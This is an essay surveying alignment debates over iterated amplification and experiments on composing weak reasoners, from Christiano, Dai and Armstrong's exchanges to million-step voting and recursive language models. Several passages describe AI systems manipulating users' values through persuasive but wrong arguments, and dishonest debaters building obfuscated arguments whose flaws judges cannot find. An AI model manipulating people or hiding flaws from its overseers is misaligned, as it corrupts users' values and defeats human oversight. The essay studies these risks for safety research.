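An AI could accidentally corrupt its users' values while trying to help them. It might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, or invent entertainments they can't resist. It might also generate a wrong but extremely persuasive moral argument. Even asking people what they want is risky if the AI tries a great many questions, because it may in effect be searching for the ones that produce strange answers.

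One reader trusted gut feeling to catch such mistakes. If a grand theory of society says that we must kill a whole class of people, we feel that the theory is wrong. Dai replied that instincts also come from a narrow range of experience. He imagined a computer game in which apparently sentient creatures have evolved by accident, and asked whether the player may switch it off. He also asked whether saving the game first would help, and whether it matters if the player never means to resume it or if an identical copy is running on the same machine. Instinct gives little guidance here. Leaving the game on isn't automatically safe either, since it may waste resources that could do more good elsewhere.

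Another reader asked how a person's values could be wrong at all, since the standard for judging them seems to be those values themselves. Dai answered that a person's values probably make sense only in a small range of possible situations and are more or less random outside it. He thought it would be a mistake to treat those random responses as what the person really wants and then maximise them.

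Shah thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange. Dai agreed that instinct and reasoning can check each other, but said that both can be wrong in the same direction, and that one can overrule the other. He suggested that people had already exploited this weakness in others through Nazism and cults, and he expected a powerful AI to do it far more effectively.

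Dai also expected people to use their AIs to change one another's values on purpose. Training an AI to manipulate someone is easier than training one to defend them, because a manipulative AI can measure whether its target has accepted the new belief. A defending AI has no such measure, since nobody knows how to distinguish manipulation from useful conversation. Cutting off all outside contact would protect a person but also stop their moral development. Dai thought that people who are unsure of their values would be at a disadvantage, because those who feel certain can tell their AIs to block any message that might change those values.

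### Speeding up some kinds of thinking more than others

Dai had a related worry about pace, which he explained by analogy to the polynomial hierarchy, a ranking of problems in computer science. At the bottom are problems that a computer can solve quickly. The next level includes problems where it can quickly check a proposed answer, such as a completed sudoku. Higher still are questions like whether there is a move that works against every possible reply, and each further level adds another alternation between move and reply. Dai feared that several approaches to alignment would speed up the kinds of thinking that resemble the lower levels, while philosophy might belong much higher or outside the hierarchy, or nobody might know how to state it as a problem of this kind.

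Dai imagined a world without nuclear weapons in which somebody creates an aligned AI that is brilliant at designing them and only slightly better than people at everything else. If several nations have this AI, they build the weapons early, even though everyone would rather nobody built them and every copy of the AI is doing what its user asks. A reader objected that an AI without this talent would soon acquire it if its user wanted the weapons, and Dai agreed. He suggested that AIs skilled at coordination might agree to hold back, but he wasn't sure that a corrigible AI could keep such an agreement if its user told it not to.

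Christiano shared the general concern. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, he wrote that AI might be better, relative to humans, at tasks with rapid feedback than at those without it. Moral philosophy is one case, because no experiment shows whether a theory of fairness is right. He was more worried about two other cases, in which AI makes destructive technology available without making people better at cooperating, or produces new kinds of AI faster than researchers learn to align them. He also thought amplification might be a good approach to the general problem. Amplification builds long arguments from small steps that people can judge, so it doesn't need an outside score and could help philosophy more than ordinary training does. But this requires that philosophy can be done in small steps, which nobody had shown.

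### Learning values without a theory of value

In the spring of 2018, Dai asked Christiano how workers who see only fragments of a task would represent what a user values. Christiano imagined notes saying that in situations like {x} the user mostly cares about {y}, but that this might change if the system influenced {z}. Each bracket stood for a large collection of further notes. The workers would start without a theory of value, improvise much as people do, and make their methods more formal over time.

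Dai worried that, in the short run, the group's improvised method for learning what others value would be much worse than the one people already have. People inherit some sense of what others value and learn more over a lifetime, through changes in the brain that nobody understands, but the group begins with none of this.

Dai worried about how the group would improve its method in the long run. People can sometimes notice flaws in how they think about right and wrong, and correct them through reflection. He suggested that this ability might also depend on changes in the brain that nobody can describe. If the workers have only a poor substitute for it, the group may make its method worse, or improve it too slowly to keep up with other kinds of progress. It may also fail to notice either problem.

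Dai thought these risks were independent, so good results in the short run would be little evidence about the long run. A system could learn what its users want this year and still be bad at revising its ideas about what is good over a century. Language models have made the short-run worry less pressing for systems that can read whole requests, but whether they can reflect well on human values is still an open question.

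Christiano saw no sharp change between the short run and the long run. He also asked why Dai had singled out learning values and philosophy, when amplification might fail to reproduce thousands of other abilities, such as negotiating treaties or anticipating problems five years ahead. Dai replied that an AI could replace most of those with planning, philosophical reasoning or lessons from historical data. But planning requires some idea of which outcomes are good, so an AI that is bad at learning values or at philosophy will do worse at many other things.

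### Leaving hard questions open

As with misunderstood requests, Christiano's main reply was that the system can admit it doesn't know or leave the question to some other process. In Armstrong's story, a minister who did this would warn the king that the summary might sway his decision, and advise him to put off anything irreversible. Christiano accepted that moral progress might slow compared with other kinds of progress, and that dangerous misunderstandings might become more common.

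This makes the task much smaller, but the minister still has to recognise which questions to leave open. Christiano saw no reason to expect the system to be consistently overconfident. He argued that a system sophisticated enough to behave reasonably in the short run must already be able to avoid catastrophic overconfidence. Dai still doubted that an improvised method would reveal its own limits.

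Waiting also has risks. Dai doubted that caution about values would work well while every other field was advancing very fast. An AI would face many choices that it couldn't make without knowing its user's values, and it might not know how to ask about them without influencing the answer. A very cautious AI might do almost nothing useful, while a less cautious one might corrupt its user despite trying hard not to.

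In the discussion of Dai's December posts, Christiano distinguished overseers, who train the system to reason corrigibly, from users, who receive its help once it is finished. He compared an overseer to an engineer at Google and a user to somebody visiting the company's website. Developers can choose and train overseers and limit what they see, but they can't replace the users. To protect users, Christiano suggested studying how people deliberate well and what corrupts their values, building AIs that are good at helping people work out what they want, and choosing careful default settings for technology that could manipulate them. Any powerful AI that serves people would need most of these measures, so the objection specific to amplification is about the values of overseers, not users, because training builds overseers' flaws into the system.

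Christiano also pointed out that people have the same weaknesses without AI. Anyone who has to settle a moral question in a hurry may get it wrong. Over the last few centuries, compulsory schooling, new kinds of work, weaker family ties and the decline of religion have all changed people's values. He thought it plausible that these caused more changes in values that people would not endorse than AI will. Dai expected AI to have a much greater effect than earlier changes in communication, because most conversations between people would eventually pass through it. He wanted an AI that was as competent at moral philosophy as at science and persuasion, though he didn't require it never to make moral errors.

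The comparison with unaided humans is a fair answer to anyone who demands perfection, but it is less reassuring about how quickly values might change. Schooling changed values over generations, so people had time to notice and object.

Dai suggested that an AI's ultimate goal could refer to what a group of simulated people would conclude about the hard questions after long reflection in a safe and familiar environment. No available computer could run such a simulation, so for the time being the AI would learn from real people and treat what it learned as a hint about those conclusions. If real people later became corrupted, the AI might by then be powerful enough to work out its aims from the original goal.

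Shah worried that sheltered people would misjudge experiences they had never had. The writer Christopher Hitchens, for example, considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique until he underwent it. Christiano answered that the simulated people could choose any experience they thought would improve their judgement. A bigger difficulty for Christiano's approach is that Dai's AI would have to resist real people who tried to change its ultimate goal. It would be safer from their mistakes only if it were less corrigible.

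### Do the errors add up?

A flaw that passes unchanged from one round of improvement to the next can still do more damage as the system grows. One commenter imagined an AI that, at every round, has no concern for how much energy it uses. It starts at one watt and uses ten times as much after each round. After 10 rounds it needs 10 gigawatts, which is clearly a problem, and after 19 it needs 10 billion gigawatts, which would be a catastrophe.

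Armstrong feared that the flaws themselves would change. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, he described the process as a random walk through the space of possible minds. Because H judges each step by imperfect local criteria and nobody has specified where the walk should end, he saw no reason to expect it to end somewhere good.

A simple model shows what the disagreement turns on. Let the error be the distance between the values a system acts on and those its user would endorse after careful thought. Suppose each round multiplies the existing error by *r* and adds a new error of size 1:

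| What happens to old errors | Total error |
|---|---|
| They shrink by a fifth each round (*r* = 0.8) | Levels off at 5 |
| They stay, and new errors point in random directions (*r* = 1) | About 10 after 100 rounds |
| They stay, and new errors all point the same way (*r* = 1) | 100 after 100 rounds |
| They grow by a tenth each round, with new errors in the same direction (*r* = 1.1) | About 1,160 after 50 rounds |

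Armstrong's random walk belongs in the second row. His example of an overseer who keeps approving the most persuasive plans is closer to the third, because the selection always pushes in the same direction. Christiano was hoping for the first, since his basin of attraction is a claim that old errors shrink.

Dai objected that the basin might move. He imagined an AI that openly offers to discuss whether its user should value X. It answers every question truthfully, but it gives too much weight to certain kinds of moral argument and presents them very clearly, so the user ends up wrongly convinced about X. Dai thought there was no basin if corrigibility means serving the user as they were before the conversation. If it means serving the user as they are now, the AI already counts as corrigible, so nothing corrects either the AI or the user.

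Christiano confirmed that he meant the current user. In his view, the AI should influence people's values only in the way they want, so that they are no worse off than if they had reflected without it. Dai replied that many people have only a vague idea of how they want their values to change, so the AI's own habits would determine the change. Small errors about what people want here could "snowball into large amounts of value drift". The correction Christiano relied on can therefore keep the AI close to its user while both drift away from what the user would have wanted at the start.

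In September 2018, after talking to Christiano, Armstrong returned to the idea that each system checks its successor. Christiano had confirmed that "aligned" here meant that a system avoids unaligned actions and judges its successor in a way that passes this property on. Armstrong doubted that any useful property could be passed from system to system. He expected any such property to fail at some step, to be too narrow, or to already contain a full account of human values, in which case the steps would add nothing. He also allowed that a good property might survive but that developers would need only one or two rounds.

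A reader calculated how small risks compound over a long chain. If the property has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each round, it has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 100 rounds but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000. Developers can't easily avoid this by taking fewer, larger steps, because each system would then have to judge a successor much more capable than itself. The calculation assumes that later rounds never repair a failure. Another reader suggested that they might, if an early system knew that it didn't know how best to help and kept asking people for feedback through many rounds.

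That repair works only if people's thinking tends to improve. In a discussion in early 2017, Dai argued that without experiments or proofs to check their ideas, people's views tend to diverge, as they have in religion and politics. Christiano argued that people don't have to solve every philosophical problem, as long as they can take some step towards becoming wiser without losing their values, and then take another. Later that year, in the discussion of *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, he agreed that researchers would need to understand deliberation better before they could be confident in any alignment scheme.

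Christiano came to put more weight on the problem. His later essay *Decoupling deliberation from competition* proposes that AIs compete on people's behalf while people work out separately what they want. In the comments, he rated the value that might be lost through bad deliberation as about as important as AI alignment, and guessed that the problem received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment. Dai thought the loss could easily exceed half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed a loss of 10 per cent from mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent from harder ones.

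## What have experiments shown about composing weak reasoners?

The worry that an amplified group will magnify flaws in human values assumes that the group can do powerful work. Christiano and his critics never agreed on a single test of whether it can, but they described what would persuade them. Yudkowsky asked for a case in which no member has time to learn the key idea, as with Hessian-free optimization. Dai wanted to see a group at least as good as the best machine work through a hard task, from the top question to the smallest. Christiano hoped to find simpler tasks on which he and Yudkowsky would predict different results.

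A success would therefore be most convincing if the group found the steps itself, its members were too weak to do the task alone, and the task needed tacit expertise. An especially demanding test would ask people with little time to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook that none of them had read, but researchers began with something much easier.

### Puzzles with the steps supplied

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues trained a neural network by iterated amplification on five puzzles, with a program in place of the human. One puzzle starts with a table that gives every six-digit string of 0s and 1s a value of −1, 0 or 1. The network has to add up the values of all the strings that match a pattern such as 0??1??, which matches sixteen strings because each question mark can stand for either digit. The program splits the question into 00?1?? and 01?1??, which match eight each, and adds the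 two answers.

The network starts by answering at random, but the program can look up the value of any complete string. The network therefore learns those values first, then patterns with one question mark, then two. In the end it answers the original question without splitting it.

A network trained on its own amplified output learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computing. The program that split questions into smaller ones had to demonstrate its method only 6,000 to 24,000 times per puzzle, while training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Yudkowsky had doubted that a system could keep improving this way without an outside score like the one in Go. The network did improve this way on these puzzles, but the researchers had written the splitting program, so every split was correct.

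The network began weak, and the puzzles needed no tacit expertise. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results gave no information about whether people can break down interesting real tasks. OpenAI said it had not yet used a human to provide the training signal because that would introduce complications.

They still thought real tasks would probably divide well enough. A group doesn't have to be efficient, since ten copies that do 10 per cent better than one still produce something worth learning from. The copies can also work one after another, and they have no office politics. These are good reasons to expect a group to gain something from working together, but they don't show that the gains continue until the group can do what none of its members could learn to do.

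### Ten minutes each

*Solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment that ran from September to November 2018, in which chains of people worked on programming problems. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed their code and notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. The chains solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

One player remembered opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the document took the player's whole ten-minute turn. The player made the most progress when someone had left a task that could be understood on its own. For a problem about prime numbers, for example, a newcomer could write a fast test of whether a number is prime without understanding the rest. Fixing bugs was harder because it often required understanding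 both the problem and the program. In at least one document, players worked out for themselves that they should spend some turns only on tidying the notes.

The players could already program, and they had to find the steps themselves. The problems also needed some of the judgement that programmers can't easily write down, such as a sense of which approach is worth pursuing. This made the experiment closer than the puzzles to what the critics had asked for, although one person with more time could have solved the problems.

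The results fit the commenters' worry that short-lived workers would spend all their time catching up. But one of the people behind the experiment thought there was little to conclude, because the trouble might have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software.

A commenter on the experiment pointed to *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, which tested how people improve their use of a tool when each can pass only limited information to the next. Passing on a theory of why something worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because they stopped experimenting too soon. A chain of people can therefore improve a method that none of them understands, at least if each can try it and see how well it works.

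### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020), whose researchers included William Saunders, tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can together judge whether the whole argument is sound. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert chose quotations to rebut them. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The group accepted the original claim only if every step passed.

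The researchers collected 2,722 judgements. People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With two levels of supporting evidence, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, and rejected the rest.

These figures make the method look more reliable than it was, because the researchers chose the rule for combining judgements after seeing the data. Judges disagreed widely, so small changes to the rule changed the results a lot. Under a rule that passed a step if about three quarters of its judges thought it more likely true than false, only 60 per cent of the accepted claims were true.

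Many of the errors occurred because the relevant evidence was spread across a review. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which the full text made fairly clear, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate. But these details were scattered through a review of about 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal could quote only about 200. In another review, a long paragraph praised a film by describing its scenes sympathetically, though no single sentence conveyed much about the film's quality.

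The experiment tested tacit expertise, because a fluent reader picks up irony and tone without being able to say exactly how. This expertise was often lost when the work was split. The experiment did not test whether a group can find the steps, because experts who had read the whole review supplied them. The judges were ordinary people who could easily have read the review themselves.

### Summaries of summaries

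In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, used a language model instead of people, and whole novels instead of single pages. The model, OpenAI's GPT-3, could take in only about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, while the novels it trained on averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed rule cut each book into short passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book.

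People trained the model by writing summaries and choosing the better of two. They could do this without reading the book, because they judged each summary only against the text it summarized. The researchers estimated that collecting the same feedback on whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" tested its method on 40 popular books from 2020 that were not in the model's training data. People who had read the books rated just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries 6 out of 7, and over 15 per cent 5 out of 7. On average, the summaries were much worse than those written by people, and many read like lists of events. Ratings for whole books were lower than for any of the individual summarizing steps, because mistakes at each level carried over into the next.

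The model saw only part of a chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks for the heroine's hand, and it reported a proposal of marriage. The full chapter makes it clear that he is asking her to dance. Wu and colleagues also described a problem that a better rule for dividing the text might not fix. A novel can build up love or resentment through dozens of small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. The theme is then lost in the first round of summaries, and later rounds can't recover it.

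In this experiment, a fixed rule supplied the steps, and the model was weak by today's standards. The task also needed tacit expertise, since people can tell what matters in a story without having a rule for it. Training gave the model some of that expertise, but it couldn't restore information that the summaries had left out. Current models can read an entire novel at once, so they no longer need this method for books, but the problem remains for anything too long for them to read at once.

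### How small errors add up

Even rare mistakes of this kind can make a long task likely to fail. Suppose each step has a probability *p* of going wrong, the errors are independent, and one error ruins the result. A task with *n* steps then succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1 per cent and *n* is 1,000, the probability of success is about 37 per cent.

Now let three copies do every step and take the majority answer. In the worst case, where wrong copies all give the same wrong answer, the vote fails if at least two of them are wrong. The probability of that is

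3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³,

or about three in a million. The task now succeeds 99.7 per cent of the time.

Over a million steps, success is practically impossible without voting, and with three votes per step the chance is only about 5 per cent. More votes would help, but only if the copies' errors are independent. If there is a one-in-a-million chance at each step that every copy makes the same mistake, the chance of getting through a million steps is at most 37 per cent, no matter how many copies vote.

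### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried composing weak reasoners to solve the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Reasoning models tested in 2025 could usually write out the solution for five or six disks, or up to 63 moves, but almost always failed with more. Meyerson and colleagues used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves.

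The system chose each move using separate calls to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before it answers. Each call received the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. For each move, the system kept making calls until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

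*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ),

where *k* is the lead required. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent and a lead of three, this is about one in a billion. The chance of completing all the moves is then about 99.9 per cent. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more voting.

Splitting the work as finely as possible makes the votes useful. If one call had to produce 10,000 moves with the same error rate per move, it would get them all right about once in 22,000 attempts, so the votes would rarely include two correct answers. With one move per call, most answers agree and the system can quickly identify the ones that don't.

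The system solved the puzzle without error, but only after the researchers had dealt with mistakes that separate runs made on the same step. In a trial on 10,000 steps, two runs never went wrong on the same step, but in the full puzzle the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. The researchers therefore threw away overlong and badly formatted answers, which reduced shared mistakes, although one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

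This is strong evidence that a group can be far more reliable than its members. Christiano's reliability amplification used the same idea, though he worried that honest copies may not agree when a decision has many good answers. That problem doesn't arise in the puzzle, because the strategy allows exactly one correct move in each position.

This experiment is much weaker evidence about Yudkowsky's challenge. The researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, so the model calls acted much like human transistors. The task needed no tacit expertise, and a short computer program could solve it. The model was small but had already learned the method, since models usually suggest the same strategy when nobody gives them one.

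Meyerson and colleagues distinguished *insight*, coming up with a plan, from *execution*, carrying it out, and their main experiment tested only execution. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, they also had some agents propose ways to split the problem and others vote on the proposals. The results were promising, but people have known how to break multiplication into small steps for centuries. The researchers left open whether there are important problems for which nobody can feasibly find such steps.

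They also argued that tiny steps could make AI safer, because each call is given little information, is easy to monitor and has few chances to collude. Christiano had similar hopes for small inputs. But Langlois's objection applies too, since a call given one position and a fixed strategy would follow a harmful strategy as faithfully as a harmless one.

Isolating the steps has another drawback. *LEAD* (2026) compares ways of doing the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of *n* pieces swap places in (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. One method gives each call only the current position, so earlier mistakes can't confuse its reasoning. But if an earlier call returned a legal position that is off the correct path, the next call has no record of where the mistake happened. This makes it important to catch mistakes immediately, as the voting did.

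### Models that choose their own splits

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model decide how to split the work. The user's text stays outside the model in a file or variable. The model receives the text's length and opening, then writes short programs that open parts of the text, call a model on those parts and save the answers. This is much like meta-execution, in which workers also refer to material they haven't read. But each call can process thousands of words, and the models are far more capable than the workers the early critics imagined.

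In the main tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 directed the work and mostly called on the smaller GPT-5-mini. One task was to answer questions using 1,000 documents totalling 6 to 11 million tokens. GPT-5 alone could take in only 272,000 tokens, so it couldn't attempt the task. The recursive system answered 91 per cent of the questions correctly.

Most of that success came from keeping the text outside the model, and the extra calls contributed little. A version that could search the stored text but not call other models scored 88 per cent, and an ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file scored 94 per cent.

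The calls mattered more on a task that required comparing almost every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, and storing the text outside the model raised the score to 44. Allowing one level of calls raised it to 58, and allowing three levels, so that calls could make further calls, raised it to 76. The test had only 20 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the improvement is large.

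Splitting a task among several calls to a model can give better or worse results than a single call, depending on the task. Qwen3-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 66 per cent on questions about computer code with no extra levels of calls, but its score fell to 56, 54 and then 44 per cent as the researchers allowed more levels. Zhang and colleagues found that the model often made mistakes in the short programs it wrote, and that a failed program in one call spoiled the work of the calls that depended on it. On the 1,000 documents, the same model improved from 46 to 69 per cent with more levels.

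The researchers also tested GPT-5.2 on long reasoning problems made of connected smaller ones. They ran the recursive system with and without hints about how to split the problems:

| Percentage solved | GPT-5.2 alone | Finds its own splits | Receives hints about splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
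| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Overall | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In logic and chess, the model divided problems well without help. In mathematics and computer science, it did much worse with the recursive system than alone until the researchers told it how to divide the problems. Finding the steps was therefore a large part of the difficulty, and the 2018 puzzles and the Towers of Hanoi did not test it.

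Models that choose how to divide a task may still need to learn how to do it. In a separate test, showing GPT-5 examples of earlier runs improved both its first attempt at dividing a task and its final answers, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks. The first attempt mattered a good deal, although models often recovered from a bad one.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter arrangement that looks more like HCH. To solve a subproblem, a model opens a fresh workspace, and a new instance receives only that workspace. The new instance can solve the subproblem or open further workspaces, but it returns only its answer. The parent doesn't receive the reasoning behind that answer, so it can't detect a flaw there without further queries.

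### The flaw that nobody can find

Voting can correct mistakes that the copies don't share, but it doesn't help if nobody can locate the mistake. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports this problem in tests of AI safety via debate, a method related to amplification, with people in place of AI systems. Two debaters defend different answers to a question and break their arguments into smaller and smaller claims until one is small enough for a judge to check. The judge follows only one path through the argument, so an honest debater has to know where the flaw in the opponent's argument is and steer the debate towards it.

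Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater gives a proof that it does, but the proof doesn't reveal the factors. The dishonest debater chooses a number X and says there is no factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing where the factors are.

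The dishonest debater can keep dividing the range. RSA-2048 is the product of two large primes, so if the range is split into a million parts, at most two contain a factor. A judge who checked 1,000 parts at random would have about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this argument would fool a judge, because the honest proof is plainly easier to check. They were more worried about ordinary arguments. As far as they could tell, someone could build a convincing wrong argument of this kind for every physics question they had been using, which included questions about icebergs, a ball on a string and a train on a circular track.

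A debater with a wrong answer can pick a supporting claim that would be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They then argue for that claim in the same way, and so on. They either end up defending something true or collect false claims that they can use to support their answer. They may not know which claims are false, so questioning the debater doesn't help.

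Honest arguments can look much like dishonest ones. Two honest arguments in the experiment had about 30 claims each when less than half complete, and judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater. By the formula for a chain of steps, 60 claims that are each 99 per cent certain give only about 55 per cent confidence in the whole argument. Both the honest and the dishonest debater say that the remaining doubts are harmless.

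This weakens Christiano's hope that other long arguments could work like mathematical proofs, because a proof is reliable only if somebody checks *every* step. Software can now check very long mathematical proofs, but not arguments about an iceberg or a business plan. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was small enough for them to find a flaw by searching at random, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. They thought many important decisions had no such argument to support them.

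Tacit expertise makes the problem worse. An expert can be rightly 90 per cent sure of an answer without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. The expert may rely on concepts and instincts from experience, which may not help them find the wrong step in somebody else's long argument. AI systems can have the same difficulty. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a computation that is short for an AI may be far too long to write out in steps that people can judge.

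### Making the arguer find the mistake

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed new rules that don't require an honest opponent to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each claim is true. The prover must then pick an estimate and show that it is too high or too low. If neither system can find a mistake, the estimator wins.

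Suppose an argument has 100 claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 99 per cent chance of being true. The prover can't show that any of these estimates is wrong, because on average they are right. If the conclusion depends on all 100 claims, it isn't safe, because the estimates are consistent with one claim always being false.

However, an estimator could give the same answer for an honest argument in which all 100 claims are true. The rules therefore favour stable arguments, which survive small changes in the estimates. If a conclusion needs any 80 of the 100 claims to be true, it fails only when at least 21 are false. If each claim has a 99 per cent chance of being true, the chance of that is under 5 per cent, even if the errors come in clusters. An honest prover should look for an argument of this type. In software, it could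 provide many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, in their mathematical model, an honest prover whose argument is stable and made of solvable parts can win against any dishonest estimator. They also proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable, without needing much more computing power than the prover. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem in an earlier version.

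This is progress on the hidden-flaw problem, because a dishonest debater no longer gains by making the flaw hard to find. But the rules also reject a true conclusion if the prover can find only unstable arguments for it. Arguments with long chains of essential steps are often unstable, and the textbook on relativity or a new algorithm might depend on them. The result is also a theorem about idealised debaters, so it doesn't show how trained models would behave or whether they could find stable arguments for practical questions.

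### Strong models called many times

AI has become much more capable since the debate began. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Developers run these models individually or in large teams. Inventing a new algorithm is therefore now a feasible test.

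But these successes don't settle whether weak reasoners can combine into a strong one, because the models being combined are already strong. In Yudkowsky's example, each worker starts the day knowing only arithmetic. A copy of GPT-5 starts every call with calculus, general relativity and much of what people have written about both, so the understanding doesn't have to be spread across many copies. Extra calls let it handle longer texts, catch mistakes and keep track of more parts of a problem. These gains are useful, but they are different from a group understanding something that none of its members does.

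The models also acquired their abilities before anyone combined them, by learning from huge amounts of human text and from trial and error. Developers who start with such capable models can't trust the group on the grounds that its members are weak, and they can't tell from the group's success whether amplification could have produced those abilities.

One result is a little closer to the original question. Zhang and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, a small model that handled long texts badly, and trained it on 1,000 examples of the much larger Qwen3-Coder dividing up tasks. Its scores as a recursive system rose by a median of 28 per cent, and on three kinds of task it came close to GPT-5 working alone. Most of the training examples were about unrelated subjects, so the small model had learned something general about splitting work. But it learned this from a stronger model, and GPT-5 alone was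 a weak baseline because some of the texts were too long for it to read.

A more direct test is now possible, though none of the experiments described here runs it. Researchers could train a language model on text with all calculus removed, check that a single short call can't work out calculus, and then use a very large number of such calls to try to solve a problem that needs it. For comparison, they could give one long run the same total computing time. If the group of calls succeeded, researchers would also need to check its records to see how. The calls might have built up the idea through steps that made sense to them, as Christiano hoped, or tried millions of formulas and kept the one that worked.
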